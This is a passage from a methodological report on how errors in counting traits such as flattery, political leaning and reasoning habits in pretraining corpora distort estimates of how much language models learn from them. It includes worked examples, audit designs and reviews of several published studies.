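False positives, neutral documents wrongly labelled partisan, are harder to correct for. The 14% false-positive rate measured on news can't hold for Dolma 3, because the classifier would then have flagged at least 14% of the corpus, and it flagged only about 6%. Using the news rate in the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a negative share of partisan documents.

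This is because neutral news articles are often about politics, which makes them easy to mistake for partisan ones, while few of the neutral documents in the researchers' six datasets are about politics. In a sample of 30,000 of those documents, the largest groups by subject were casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic, and only 658 documents were about government and elections. The false-positive rate on these documents is surely much lower than 14%, but nobody knows how much lower, because the test set drawn from the pretraining data contained no neutral documents.

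Even a low rate of wrongly labelled neutral documents could change the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. Suppose such documents made up 2% of Dolma 3, which is a third of everything the classifier flagged. If half of them had been labelled left and half right, removing them would raise the ratio from 1.77 to about 2.4. If all of them had been labelled left, removing them would lower it to about 0.85, and right-leaning documents would be in the majority. The second case is unlikely because, judging by the precision figures for news, each model's wrong labels were split fairly evenly between left and right. Testing the classifier on a few thousand neutral web documents would narrow the range considerably.

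### The check by news outlet and the correlation with models

Ceron and colleagues also checked the imbalance by document source. They classed 94 news outlets as left- or right-leaning based on human labels of each outlet's articles, then matched the outlets to web addresses in the corpora. In Dolma 3, 1.09% of documents came from left-leaning outlets and 0.20% from right-leaning ones, a ratio of more than five to one.

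This check supports the direction of the result, but less strongly than it appears to. The list contains 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, so a corpus that drew equally on every outlet would also show a large imbalance. The check covers little more than 1% of the corpus, and it leaves out blogs, which supplied a larger share of the right-leaning documents than of the left-leaning ones in the 2025 version. The paper calls the check classifier-free, but its appendix also describes restricting the analysis to documents the classifier had labelled left or right. If so, some of the classifier's errors carry over into the check.

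The researchers measured how strongly documents and models supported or opposed eight kinds of policy, such as restricting migration and expanding environmental protection. Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset, the correlation between the documents' positions and the model's averaged 0.88. Each correlation rests on only eight points, so the individual figures are uncertain. For Falcon 2 and the RefinedWeb corpus, the correlation was also 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia and the Pile, it was 0.66, and the interval included zero.

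The wording of the policies probably makes the correlation look stronger. The left-leaning position is to support four of them, such as expanding the welfare state, and to oppose the other four, such as restricting migration. If a corpus leans left on all eight, its documents will mostly support the first four and oppose the rest, and so will the answers of any left-leaning model. The eight points then fall into two groups, which is enough to produce a high correlation even if how strongly the model leans on each policy is unrelated to how strongly the corpus does. Rewording the policies so that support is always the left-leaning position would remove this effect. If the correlation were still strong, it would be much better evidence that frequencies in the text predict a model's opinions on individual issues.

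Ceron and colleagues offer some evidence of a finer match between corpora and models. Law and order has the weakest leaning in most of the corpora and also in most of the models. However, the classifier that judged the documents' positions had its lowest precision, 0.69, on this policy. Labelling errors in both directions tend to pull a measured leaning towards the middle, so the text may lean more clearly on law and order than was measured.

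### Reasoning habits in mathematical text

A classifier can also count habits of reasoning, which have no fixed vocabulary or topic. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied why two models of similar size responded so differently to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. They trained both on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

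Before this training, Qwen already showed more of four behaviors: checking results (verification), abandoning an approach that isn't working (backtracking), dividing a problem into steps (subgoal setting) and working backwards from the answer (backward chaining). To estimate how common these behaviors are in pretraining text, the researchers had a larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, count the instances of each one in 200,000 random documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. They report that backtracking and verification were infrequent even in these collections.

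This is plausible, because people who publish a solution usually leave out their dead ends. But the paper reports no comparison between the classifier's labels and a human reader's, so the recall and false-positive rate are unknown. A classifier could easily mistake a proof by contradiction for backtracking, or count a textbook's advice to check your work as verification. When a behavior is rare, a few such mistakes per hundred documents could account for most of the measured frequency.

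The measure is also an average number of instances per document, so one long forum thread full of false starts can raise it as much as dozens of short pages. The researchers used a different classifier, GPT-4o-mini, to count the behaviors in the models' own answers, so comparing the two counts would combine two unknown sets of errors. The comparison couldn't show how much exposure Qwen or Llama had to the behaviors, because their developers haven't published the pretraining data.

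The training experiments are stronger evidence. Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display the behaviors. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. It did equally well when all the example solutions were wrong but still displayed the behaviors. When the examples had no reasoning, or only placeholder text of the same length, accuracy stayed around 30–35%.

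They then tried the same with ordinary mathematical text. They used the classifier to divide documents from OpenWebMath into a set that showed the behaviors and a set that hardly did. They had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, with 8.3 million tokens in each set, and continued Llama's pretraining on one set or the other before reinforcement learning. Llama performed about as well as Qwen after training on the first set, but improved only a little after training on the second.

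This experiment tolerates a good deal of classifier error, because misclassified documents would have made the two sets more alike, which would normally shrink the difference between the models. But the difference may not have come from what the classifier found. According to the appendix, the model that rewrote the documents was instructed to include the behaviors in the first set and was given no such instruction for the second. The rewriting may therefore have added many of the behaviors, including to documents that the classifier had wrongly selected.

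The result supports the claim that text rich in these behaviors prepares a model to improve. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, used a different method and found that passages exploring alternative solutions in fine-tuning data also helped reasoning. But the rewriting experiment compares one enriched dataset with one impoverished one, and the rewriting changed how often the behaviors appeared in at least the enriched one. It can't show how many naturally occurring examples a model needs, which would require a validated count and several amounts of exposure.

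## How counting errors change the apparent relationship

After counting several traits, researchers usually plot behavior scores against the counts, fit a line, and report its slope, for example 20 points for every tenfold increase in documents. Counting errors that differ between traits can flatten the line, steepen it, bend it, or produce a slope where no relationship exists. The numbers below are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

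### Random error flattens the line

Suppose one trait's count is twice its true value, another's is a third of its true value, and the errors are unrelated to how common the traits are or how strongly the model shows them. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* calls this kind of error multiplicative classical error, in which the observed value is the true value times a random factor. On a logarithmic axis, these errors scatter the points left and right.

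A point at the far right of the plot is usually there partly because the trait is common and partly because its error was positive. Its true frequency is less extreme than its count, and so is its behavior score. The reverse happens at the far left, and the fitted line comes out flatter than the true one. *Reflection on modern methods* gives the standard formula:

observed slope = true slope × var(true) / (var(true) + var(error))

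Here var(true) is the variance of the true log frequencies, and var(error) is the variance of the errors on the same scale.

Suppose the true log frequencies of facts have a standard deviation of 1.0, so a typical fact is about ten times more or less common than the average one. The counting errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, or about a factor of two. The variances are then 1.0 and 0.09, and a true slope of 20 points per tenfold increase in frequency would be measured as about 18. Now suppose the true frequencies of traits vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the errors are larger, at 0.5. The variances are then 0.16 and 0.25, and the same true slope would be measured as about 8.

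The model responds to frequency the same way in both cases, but someone comparing the two plots would conclude that repetition matters much less for traits. Only about half of the gap between 18 and 8 comes from worse counting. If the researcher counted traits as accurately as facts, the apparent slope for traits would rise only to 13, because the same errors flatten the slope more when the true frequencies are close together. Leaving out the rarest traits can flatten it further by narrowing the range of frequencies.

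The flattened slope is still the one to use for predicting a model's score on a new trait counted with the same search in the same corpus, because the new count has errors of the same kind. But it is the wrong slope for deciding how much text to add, because it overstates the amount needed. In the example, raising a trait's score by 20 points takes ten times as many documents, but the observed slope implies more than 300 times as many.

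### False positives create a threshold

False positives can have the opposite effect. The classifier in the previous section, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, gave counts of 1.30%, 0.58%, 0.51% and 0.50% for traits with true frequencies of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. If a model scores 80, 60, 40 and 20 on these traits, its scores rise by 20 points for each tenfold increase in true frequency. The counts span less than half a power of ten, so the same 60-point rise gives an average slope of about 145 points per tenfold increase from the rarest trait to the most common. A least-squares line through the four points has a slope of about 111, more than five times too steep.

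The line also bends. Its slope is more than 3,000 points per tenfold increase in the count between the two rarest traits, about 350 between the middle two, and 57 between the two most common. The score climbs from 20 to 60 as the count goes from 0.50% to 0.58%, then rises more gently. The model seems not to learn a trait until about half a percent of the training documents show it, and then to learn it suddenly.

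The apparent threshold is at 0.5% because that is the classifier's false-positive rate. The true relationship has no threshold. A developer who believed the threshold was real might leave a harmful trait in the corpus as long as its count stayed close to 0.5%. But the trait with a count of 0.51% already has a score of 40. Its true frequency could rise tenfold, adding another 20 points to its score, while its count rose only to 0.58%.

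Epidemiologists know a milder version of this effect from studies that compare groups, such as towns, by the share of people exposed to something. A proxy count is also a share, of documents rather than people. Brenner, Savitz and colleagues (1992) showed in *Effects of Nondifferential Exposure Misclassification in Ecologic Studies* that misclassifying individuals makes the association between exposure and illness look too strong in these group comparisons. The same errors make it look too weak in studies that record each person's exposure and illness.

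Webster (2007), in *Bias magnification in ecologic studies*, gives an example with two groups, in which 20% and 90% of people are exposed and 24% and 73% fall ill. A test that correctly classifies 80% of exposed people and 80% of unexposed people would measure the exposed shares as 32% and 74%. The same rise in illness then occurs over a narrower range of measured exposure, so the slope increases from 0.70 to 1.17. In general, equal error rates in every group multiply the slope by 1 / (recall − false-positive rate).

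For the classifier above, that factor is only 1.26, but it applies to a linear axis, and frequency plots use a logarithmic one. False positives add about half a percentage point to every measured frequency. This barely changes the figure for a trait found in 20% of documents, but it multiplies the figure for the rarest trait by about 500.

Webster also points out that classical random error still flattens the slope in comparisons between groups. Trait counts can therefore contain both errors that flatten the slope and errors that steepen it. Which effect is larger depends on how rare the traits are and how much error rates vary between them.

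If the false-positive rate varies between traits, the counts can also rank rare traits in the wrong order. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.6% of documents for the rarest trait, instead of 0.5%. That trait's count rises to 0.60%, above the count for a trait a hundred times as common. Among very rare traits, the order of the counts may then reflect only which traits the classifier confuses most often with something else.

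### Differential error creates a slope from nothing

Keyword counts can make a trait's frequency appear to correlate with how well models learn it, even if every trait is equally common. In the following example, each trait appears in 1% of documents. The searches return no false positives, but their recall varies because people name some traits openly and hide others. The model also shows the openly named traits more strongly, perhaps because a fixed phrase such as "thank you" is easy to learn.

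| Trait | True frequency | Keyword recall | Proxy count | Behavior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanking | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 70 |
| Hedging | 1% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 55 |
| Flattery | 1% | 0.02 | 0.02% | 40 |
| Insinuation | 1% | 0.004 | 0.004% | 25 |

All four traits have the same exposure, and their scores differ because the model learns some better than others. But each count is five times the next lower one, and each score is 15 points higher, so the four points lie exactly on a line with a slope of about 21 points per tenfold increase in count. This slope is practically indistinguishable from a true slope of 20. The researcher would conclude that the model learns all four traits equally well and that the scores differ because of exposure.

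If the model had instead shown the hidden traits more strongly, the slope would have been about −21, and frequent exposure would seem to suppress a trait.

One formula covers both this case and the flattening caused by random error. When a search returns no false positives, the log of the count is the log of the true frequency plus the log of the recall, so:

observed slope = (cov(score, log f) + cov(score, log recall)) / var(log f-hat)

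The covariance, cov, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. If recall is unrelated to the score, the second covariance is zero and variation in recall only flattens the line. If all the traits are equally common, the first covariance is zero and the whole slope comes from recall.

Even an imperfect correlation between recall and behavior can seriously distort the observed slope. In the random-error example, the true slope was 20 and the observed slope was 8. Suppose the traits' scores also vary for reasons other than frequency, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If that variation has a correlation of 0.5 with log recall, the observed slope is 20, which is correct only by coincidence. If the correlation is −0.5, the observed slope is about −4, so the relationship appears reversed.

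TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, found a similar reversal in simulations. The estimated effect shrank towards zero when they used a classifier that was right 72% of the time and whose errors were unrelated to the outcome. They also tested a slightly more accurate classifier, right 74% of the time, whose labels had a correlation of −0.17 with the part of the outcome that the true variables didn't explain. This gave an estimated effect with the wrong sign.

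TeBlunthuis and colleagues also give a real example with Perspective, a widely used classifier of toxic comments. On 448,000 comments from news sites, Perspective agreed with human labels 92% of the time, but it was more likely to wrongly flag a comment as toxic if the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. When the researchers modelled toxicity using Perspective's labels, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, after allowing for whether the writer disclosed an identity. They found no such effect with human labels.

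High accuracy is weak evidence that a slope is right, but researchers seldom do more than report it. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used trained classifiers on text. Of these, 85% reported figures such as precision or recall, and only one study corrected its results for classification errors. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples in which errors were only approximately unrelated to the outcome, and warns that such errors may not bias the estimate towards zero. Many researchers nevertheless assume that errors can only weaken a real relationship, which makes a significant result look safe.

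### Errors in the behavior score

The behavior scores on the vertical axis also contain errors. Random error widens the scatter and lowers the correlation, but on average leaves the slope unchanged. Systematic error is more harmful, and questionnaires given to models seem to contain a lot of it.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 chat models personality and risk tests designed for people. Good personality questionnaires include statements scored in opposite directions. For example, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the neuroticism score, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it. A neurotic person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, but someone who tends to agree with any statement will agree with both.

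The researchers averaged each respondent's answers to the two sets of neuroticism statements. Among about 21,000 people, the two averages correlated at −0.82, as they should if people differ mainly in neuroticism. Among the models, the correlation was +0.68, so a model that agreed more with one set also tended to agree more with the other.

If ρ is this correlation, the share of the variation that comes from response bias is (1 + ρ) / 2. Response bias is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the statement. The formula gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across five personality traits, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

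The effect on a trait score depends on the questionnaire. In Meyer and colleagues' model of the answers, if a share p of the statements is reversed, the score is:

score = trait + bias × (1 − 2p)

A model that is neutral on a trait, at 3 on a five-point scale, but has a one-point bias towards agreeing will score 4 if no statements are reversed, 3 if half are, and 2 if all are. In a plot of many traits for one model, this bias raises the scores of traits whose questionnaires have few reversed statements. If those traits also have high counts, the bias creates an upward slope. Comparing models trained on different corpora would be riskier still, because most of the variation in such scores between models is unrelated to the trait.

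A bad questionnaire can pass the usual check, which is whether answers to statements about the same trait agree with one another. Psychologists often measure this agreement with Cronbach's alpha. On tests with few or no reversed statements, the models' answers produced values from 0.85 to 0.96, which most psychologists would consider good or excellent. On balanced tests, the agreement disappeared. Across 29 tests, the agreement between a model's answers correlated at −0.95 with the share of reversed statements, compared with −0.41 for people.

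Using tasks instead of questionnaires didn't solve the problem. A model that tends to pick option B appears risk-seeking if the risky lottery is always option B. Testing both orders of the options, as Tice and colleagues did, guards against this.

These results leave open whether models have traits. Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every personality statement, and the calculation scores such a model as exactly neutral however it behaves in conversation. Leaving those five out lowered the correlations, but all stayed positive. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones but still more biased than the average person, and ten is too few for firm conclusions. Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and risk, and only in post-trained models. Having a person read a model's free-form replies and look for flattery would avoid this particular bias.

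Even an accurate questionnaire might not measure how a model behaves. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared what 12 chat models reported about themselves with what they did in tasks. The tasks included a card game that rewards and punishes risk, and a sycophancy test in which the model answers a moral dilemma, sees a user's opposite opinion and may change its answer. About 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that studies of people would suggest, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

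This is weaker evidence of a split than it seems. The researchers fitted many of these links within a single model, across 27 runs that differed only in the system prompt, sampling temperature and random seed. A model's self-description varies little between such runs, and much of that variation is probably noise, so one would expect a weak link. Response bias would also hide a real link. If only 15% of the variation in a questionnaire score and half of the variation in a task score reflected a model's disposition, even a perfect link would appear as a correlation of about 0.27.

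The study's other experiment is more persuasive because it changed the self-reports by a large amount. When Han and colleagues instructed the models to play an agreeable character, self-reported agreeableness rose so much that it was clear from the scores which runs had the instruction. Sycophancy distinguished those runs only weakly and inconsistently. Similarly, an instruction to be self-controlled raised reported self-control but had no reliable effect on risk-taking. Zhao and colleagues' near-zero correlation between self-rated extraversion and energetic language at work fits the same pattern.

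With the same model and the same counts, a researcher studying agreeableness could therefore find a strong link between frequency and behavior using a questionnaire and no link using the sycophancy test. Both results could be correct, but the questionnaire result would be about how the model describes itself. Counting expressions of agreeableness might not be the right way to measure exposure for that result, since text that describes agreeable people could matter as much.

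### One judge for the corpus and the model

Errors on the two axes cause a different problem when they come from the same source. Suppose a researcher uses one language model to label flattery and three other traits in both the training documents and the tested model's answers. Each trait appears in 1% of the documents and 40% of the test conversations. The labeling model produces no false positives, but it detects 90% of the expressions of the most obvious trait, 70% and 50% of the next two, and 30% of the subtlest.

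The four traits have proxy counts of 0.9%, 0.7%, 0.5% and 0.3%, and behavior scores of 36, 28, 20 and 12. Their true frequencies are identical, as are their true behavior scores, but the plot shows the score rising about 50 points per tenfold increase in the count. The scores and counts rise together because the judge recognizes some traits better than others, and recognizes each one equally well in the training data and in the model's behavior.

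When the errors have nothing to do with the true values, the covariance between the two measurements is:

measured covariance = true covariance + covariance of the errors

If the errors are independent, the last term is zero. *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* distinguishes whether errors in exposure and outcome are independent of each other from whether either error depends on the true value of the other variable. Epidemiologists encounter dependent errors when the same people report both their exposure and their illness. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists the use of a single questionnaire for both as an exception to the rule that errors bias results towards zero. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* includes uncorrelated errors among the conditions for inferring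 a positive effect from a positive association.

Checking each axis separately can miss the problem. In the example, a validation sample that pooled all four traits would correctly put the judge's recall at 60% for documents and 60% for answers, but wouldn't show that its errors on documents match its errors on answers for each trait.

Using two judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Gandhi and colleagues used one language model to label web text and another to label models' answers, but two models trained on similar text may both miss subtle backtracking, so their errors could still be correlated.

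Using the same keyword search on the corpus and the model's replies can have the same effect as using one judge for both. If a researcher searches both for "sorry", she may find a real relationship, but it is between how often people and models write that word. A model could learn to apologize in other words without changing either count.

### Facts and traits on one axis

Counting errors affect the report's opening comparison between a fact and a trait on the same plot. Suppose a model learns facts and traits equally well, scoring 80 on anything that appears in 1% of documents and 20 points less for each tenfold drop in frequency. A trait with a true frequency of 0.01% then scores 40. Assume for now that the fact counts are correct.

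The two plots use the same model, trait and test, but different estimates of the trait's frequency. A keyword search with 1% recall estimates this trait's frequency at 0.0001%. Facts at that frequency score 0, so the trait looks 40 points better learned than they are. The classifier estimates its frequency at 0.51%, where facts score about 74, so the trait looks 34 points worse learned.

Errors in counting facts have a small effect by comparison. Kandpal and colleagues' precision implies an overcount of roughly a factor of three, which makes a difference of only about 10 points here.

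The table gives the most likely direction of bias for each proxy. The last column refers to a line fitted through many facts or many traits.

| Proxy | Usual counting error | Apparent learnability | Apparent slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the entities in a fact | Moderate overcount | Slightly too low | Slightly too flat |
| Keyword | Undercount, most severe for traits that people hide | Too high, especially for hidden traits | Too flat if recall is unrelated to behavior, otherwise wrong in either direction |
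| Documents about the trait | Usually an undercount, because most expressions are in documents about something else | Usually too high | Probably too flat, unless public discussion of the trait tracks behavior |
| Documents on a subject where the trait is common | Often an overcount | Often too low | Unpredictable, because other content on the subject may affect behavior |
| Classifier, rare traits | Large overcount from false positives | Too low | Too steep, with a false threshold |
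| Classifier, common traits | Moderate undercount | Slightly too high | About right if recall is similar across traits |

Individual cases can differ, such as when complaints about a hidden trait inflate its keyword count. Comparisons between facts and traits are least reliable when they use different proxies for each group, because the gap between the groups then includes the difference between the proxies.

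### Rankings and slopes

Some claims depend only on how traits rank, such as the claim that models show more frequent traits more strongly. Others, such as estimates of a slope, a threshold or the number of documents a model needs, also depend on the size of the counts. Counting errors can make the second kind of claim wrong without affecting the first.

In the classifier example, the error rates are the same for every trait, so a more common trait always has a higher expected count. The expected counts therefore put the four traits in the right order, even though the slope is about seven times too steep. However, in a sample of one million documents, chance typically moves each count by about 0.007 percentage points. That is as large as the gap between the two rarest traits, so their order could be reversed.

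Random error also distorts rankings, though less than it distorts slopes. In the example with a true slope of 20, if frequency alone determined the scores, random error would lower the correlation between count and score from 1 to 0.96 for facts and to 0.62 for traits. The slope for traits would shrink by about three fifths. A rank correlation would fall by about as much as the ordinary one.

Switching to ranks doesn't help when the counting errors are correlated with the behavior score. In the examples above, all four traits are equally common, yet the rank correlation is 1 both when keyword recall rises with the behavior score and when one judge labels both the corpus and the answers.

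## Sensitivity analyses that test the choice of proxy

Researchers can look for the effects of counting errors by changing the proxy, the traits or the way they select documents, and checking whether the relationship between frequency and learning changes. Some of these analyses only reuse existing machine labels, but the more informative ones require people to read documents.

### Moving the classifier threshold

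Most classifiers give each document a score, so a researcher can recount every trait at ten thresholds and refit the line each time, which is a good way to detect false positives. The example classifier gave an average slope of about 145 points per tenfold increase, when the true slope was 20. At the stricter threshold, its slope fell to about 34. A drop that large means neither figure is reliable, and its direction suggests the true slope is lower still.

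A threshold sweep misses errors that affect all the traits alike. In the previous section, one language model's uneven recall created a false slope of 50 across four equally common traits. If a stricter document threshold halves that model's recall for every trait, every count also halves, so all the points move left by the same distance on a logarithmic axis and the false slope doesn't change. A sweep also can't remove documents that the classifier confidently gets wrong, such as a sincere wedding speech that scores 0.99 for flattery.

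Keyword searches have no threshold to vary, but a researcher can drop one word at a time from the list and recount. If the count for apologies falls sharply without "sorry", most of the matches depended on that word.

### Leaving out one trait at a time

Plots of traits often have few points, so one badly counted trait can produce the whole slope. A researcher can check for this by removing each trait in turn and refitting the line.

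Ceron and colleagues recalculated the correlation with each of their eight policies left out in turn and used the spread of the results to calculate standard errors. For the Olmo 3 base model and Dolma 3, the correlation was 0.92 with a standard error of 0.04, so removing any single policy changes it little. For Pythia and the Pile, the standard error was 0.28. If one policy were responsible for all of that error, removing it would change the correlation by about 0.32. The researchers attribute the weak Pythia result to the model's many invalid answers.

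Leaving out one trait doesn't reveal a problem that involves all of them. Whichever policy is left out, the rest still fall into the same two groups, those the left supports and those it opposes. In the keyword example from the previous section, the four points lie exactly on a line, so removing any one of them leaves the slope unchanged. The result passes the test even though the whole slope came from differences in recall.

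### Control traits

A control is a case in which the researcher knows there should be no relationship. If one appears when the proxy is used, the proxy is probably the cause.

A researcher can build a control by making the true frequencies equal. She collects 1,000 hand-checked expressions of each of several traits, adds them to a sample of documents, and runs the proxy. She then plots the number it finds for each trait against the model's behavior scores. In the keyword example, the searches would find 500 expressions of thanking, 100 of hedging, 20 of flattery and 4 of insinuation. Since she added 1,000 of each, the slope can only come from differences in the proxy's recall. The test works only if she collects the expressions without using the proxy, and it will miss some errors if those expressions are more blatant than the ones in ordinary text.

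Another test uses behaviors that the counted corpus couldn't have taught, such as a developer's standard wording for refusals, which a chat model learns after pretraining. Counts in the pretraining corpus shouldn't predict how strongly the model shows these behaviors. A model trained on other data can also serve as a control, but only if its data is really different.

A control analysis needs a fair number of traits. With only four, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, compared with about 0.44 for 20 traits. A non-significant result from four traits is therefore weak evidence that the proxy is sound.

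### Proxies that make different mistakes

A result is more convincing if it also holds with a second proxy that has different errors. For example, a keyword search for flattery misses flattery that uses ordinary words. A count of documents by type, such as sales letters or fan mail, includes letters that contain no flattery and misses flattery found elsewhere. If both proxies give a similar slope between the trait's frequency and how well models learn it, neither kind of error is likely to have caused that slope alone.

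Two proxies with the same weakness can agree almost perfectly and both be wrong. Suppose a sample contains 100 flattering documents, and two language models each find 30 of them with no false positives. If their errors are independent, they should have about 9 documents in common. Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap by multiplying the two totals and dividing by the number in common. Here that gives 30 × 30 / 9 = 100, which is correct. But if both models detect only blatant flattery, they may find the same 30 documents. The formula then gives 30, which is far too low, but the models' perfect agreement makes it look trustworthy.

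*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) extends this logic to a method that corrects for errors using three or more proxies and no hand labels. The method assumes that the proxies' errors are unrelated once the analysis accounts for the true label and for measured features of each text, such as its length or style. It includes the text features because, according to evidence the paper cites, language models' errors are correlated even among documents with the same true label. The method still fails if the models share a weakness that those features don't capture.

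They recommend choosing proxies whose errors come from different sources, rather than choosing for accuracy alone. A researcher might use models from several developers, treat two models from the same developer as one group, and give the models different prompts. Human readers who haven't seen the machine labels can form another group, even if they are less accurate than the models.

With three yes-or-no proxies, however, there is generally no way to test the assumption from the data alone. Three proxies can produce eight patterns of answers, whose shares must add up to one, so the data supplies seven independent numbers. The method needs all seven to estimate seven quantities: the true frequency, three recalls and three false-positive rates. A fourth proxy leaves six numbers for checking the assumption, but Egami and Shin point out that passing the check doesn't prove that the errors are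 independent. They recommend collecting some hand labels when there is serious doubt.

A measure can also be based on a model's internal activity. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues had a chat model answer questions while showing a trait, such as sycophancy, and again while avoiding it. They subtracted the model's average internal activity in the second case from its average in the first to get a direction that represents the trait. For each prompt in a training dataset, they then measured how much further along that direction the dataset's response lay than the model's own response. This measure predicted how much the trait would change after fine-tuning on the data.

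One analysis compared the internal scores with a language model judge that read the same responses, taken from real user conversations. After the judge had removed responses that visibly showed the trait, fine-tuning on the remaining responses with the highest internal scores still strengthened the trait. Some of these responses were romantic role-play, which scored high for sycophancy. Others answered vague questions and encouraged the model to make things up.

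The judge may have counted correctly, since romantic role-play may contain no sycophancy under a reasonable definition. But its count leaves out text that changes the behavior, so it is an incomplete measure of exposure. The internal measure isn't fully independent of the judge, because a language model judge helped select the answers that defined each direction and also scored the fine-tuned models. The experiment tested fine-tuning, and the result might be different for pretraining.

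### Reporting every reasonable specification

A study of trait frequency involves many choices that have reasonable alternatives. For example, two definitions of flattery, five thresholds, three judge models, four prompts and two tests of behavior give 240 possible analyses. A researcher can run all of them and report the full range of slopes, ideally after publishing the list of choices. This makes it harder to pick a favorable analysis, deliberately or not.

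In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices matter. They use "LLM hacking" for cases in which the choice of language model or prompt leads to a wrong scientific conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They used these to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as the hypothesis that Conservative manifestos in the UK take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from machine labels with the one from human labels of the same texts.

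When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels showed none 32% of the time and a difference in the opposite direction 4% of the time. Averaged across these two kinds of case, GPT-4o's labels led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, compared with about 50% for the smallest models.

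The choice of model and prompt could change almost any conclusion. Among hypotheses for which the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4%, and at least one gave the right answer for 99.2%. For 68.3% of the real differences, some combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction. With only the seven best models, some combination still produced a false difference for 69.7% of the hypotheses that had no real difference.

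High accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. In one task, a combination with an F1 score of 93% led to a wrong one half the time. Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a significant difference, the estimated size of that difference was within 10% of the human figure in only 2.7% of cases. This matters for frequency plots because their slope depends on the size of the counts.

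Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. A result with a p-value of 0.04 from human labels and 0.06 from machine labels counts as a wrong conclusion, although the two values hardly differ. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, but they remained frequent far from it. The models tested are also older than the ones researchers would use today. Larger models did better, but in the Llama family, going from about 8 billion to 70 billion parameters improved results by only around five percentage points.

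Baumann and colleagues recommend reporting results for every model and prompt tested. A wide range of slopes is good evidence that the result depends on the proxy. A narrow range is harder to interpret, because 240 analyses may all use language models that miss the same subtle flattery. If 230 of them give a positive slope, that doesn't mean there is a 96% chance that the true slope is positive.

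### A hand-labelled audit

In an audit, people apply the stated definition of the trait to a sample of documents. To estimate the proxy's recall, they have to include documents it rejected. For a rare trait, grouping documents by classifier score and sampling some groups more heavily is more efficient than sampling the whole corpus at random.

The following audit covers a corpus of one million documents, in which the classifier flags every document that scores at least 0.5 for flattery.

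| Classifier score | Documents in corpus | Documents read | Flattering documents found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 (flagged) | 10,000 | 200 | 120 | 6,000 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 40,000 | 200 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Below 0.1 | 950,000 | 950 | 2 | 2,000 |

Each document read in the top group represents 50 in the corpus, and each one read in the bottom group represents 1,000. The corpus therefore contains an estimated 12,000 flattering documents, or 1.2%. The classifier's precision is 60%, and its recall is 6,000 out of 12,000, or 50%. The readers found 142 flattering documents among the 1,350 they read, whereas a simple random sample of the same size would have contained about 16.

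Auditing the documents that score near zero is useful even though nearly all of them are irrelevant. If the researcher had skipped them here, she would have estimated the recall at 60% and missed the kind of flattery that the classifier fails to recognize at all, which an audit has the best chance of finding. However, the estimate for this group depends on just two documents. Allowing for chance in that group alone, the recall could be anywhere from about 35% to 59%.

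An audit should measure recall for each trait separately, because average recall doesn't show whether the errors are related to behavior. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend using hand labels to test whether a classifier's errors depend on the other variables in the analysis. For a frequency plot, a simple way to do this is to plot each trait's recall against the model's behavior score. In the keyword example, recall rises with the behavior score, from 0.4% for insinuation to 50% for thanking. This plot would expose the problem, even though the result passed the leave-one-out test.

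The error bars should account for similarities between documents. If 40 of the documents read come from the same company's website, the classifier may get all of them right or all of them wrong, so they provide much less information than 40 unrelated pages. *LUCID* (2026), a study of how to evaluate reasoning by language models, analyzed individual steps in solutions to mathematical problems, and its standard errors tripled when it accounted for similarities between steps from the same problem.

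An audit can't settle what should count as flattery, because the readers apply whichever definition the researcher gives them.

### A tipping-point calculation

Even a rough audit can be useful. A researcher can calculate the tipping point, the smallest error that would erase her result, and check whether an error that large is plausible given the audit.

Suppose the proxy flags 50,000 documents for hedging and 5,000 for flattery, a tenfold difference. The number of correctly flagged documents equals the count times the precision, and it also equals the true number of expressions times the recall. The true frequency is therefore:

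f = f-hat × precision / recall

If the precision is the same for both traits, it cancels out of the comparison:

true ratio = 10 × (recall for flattery / recall for hedging)

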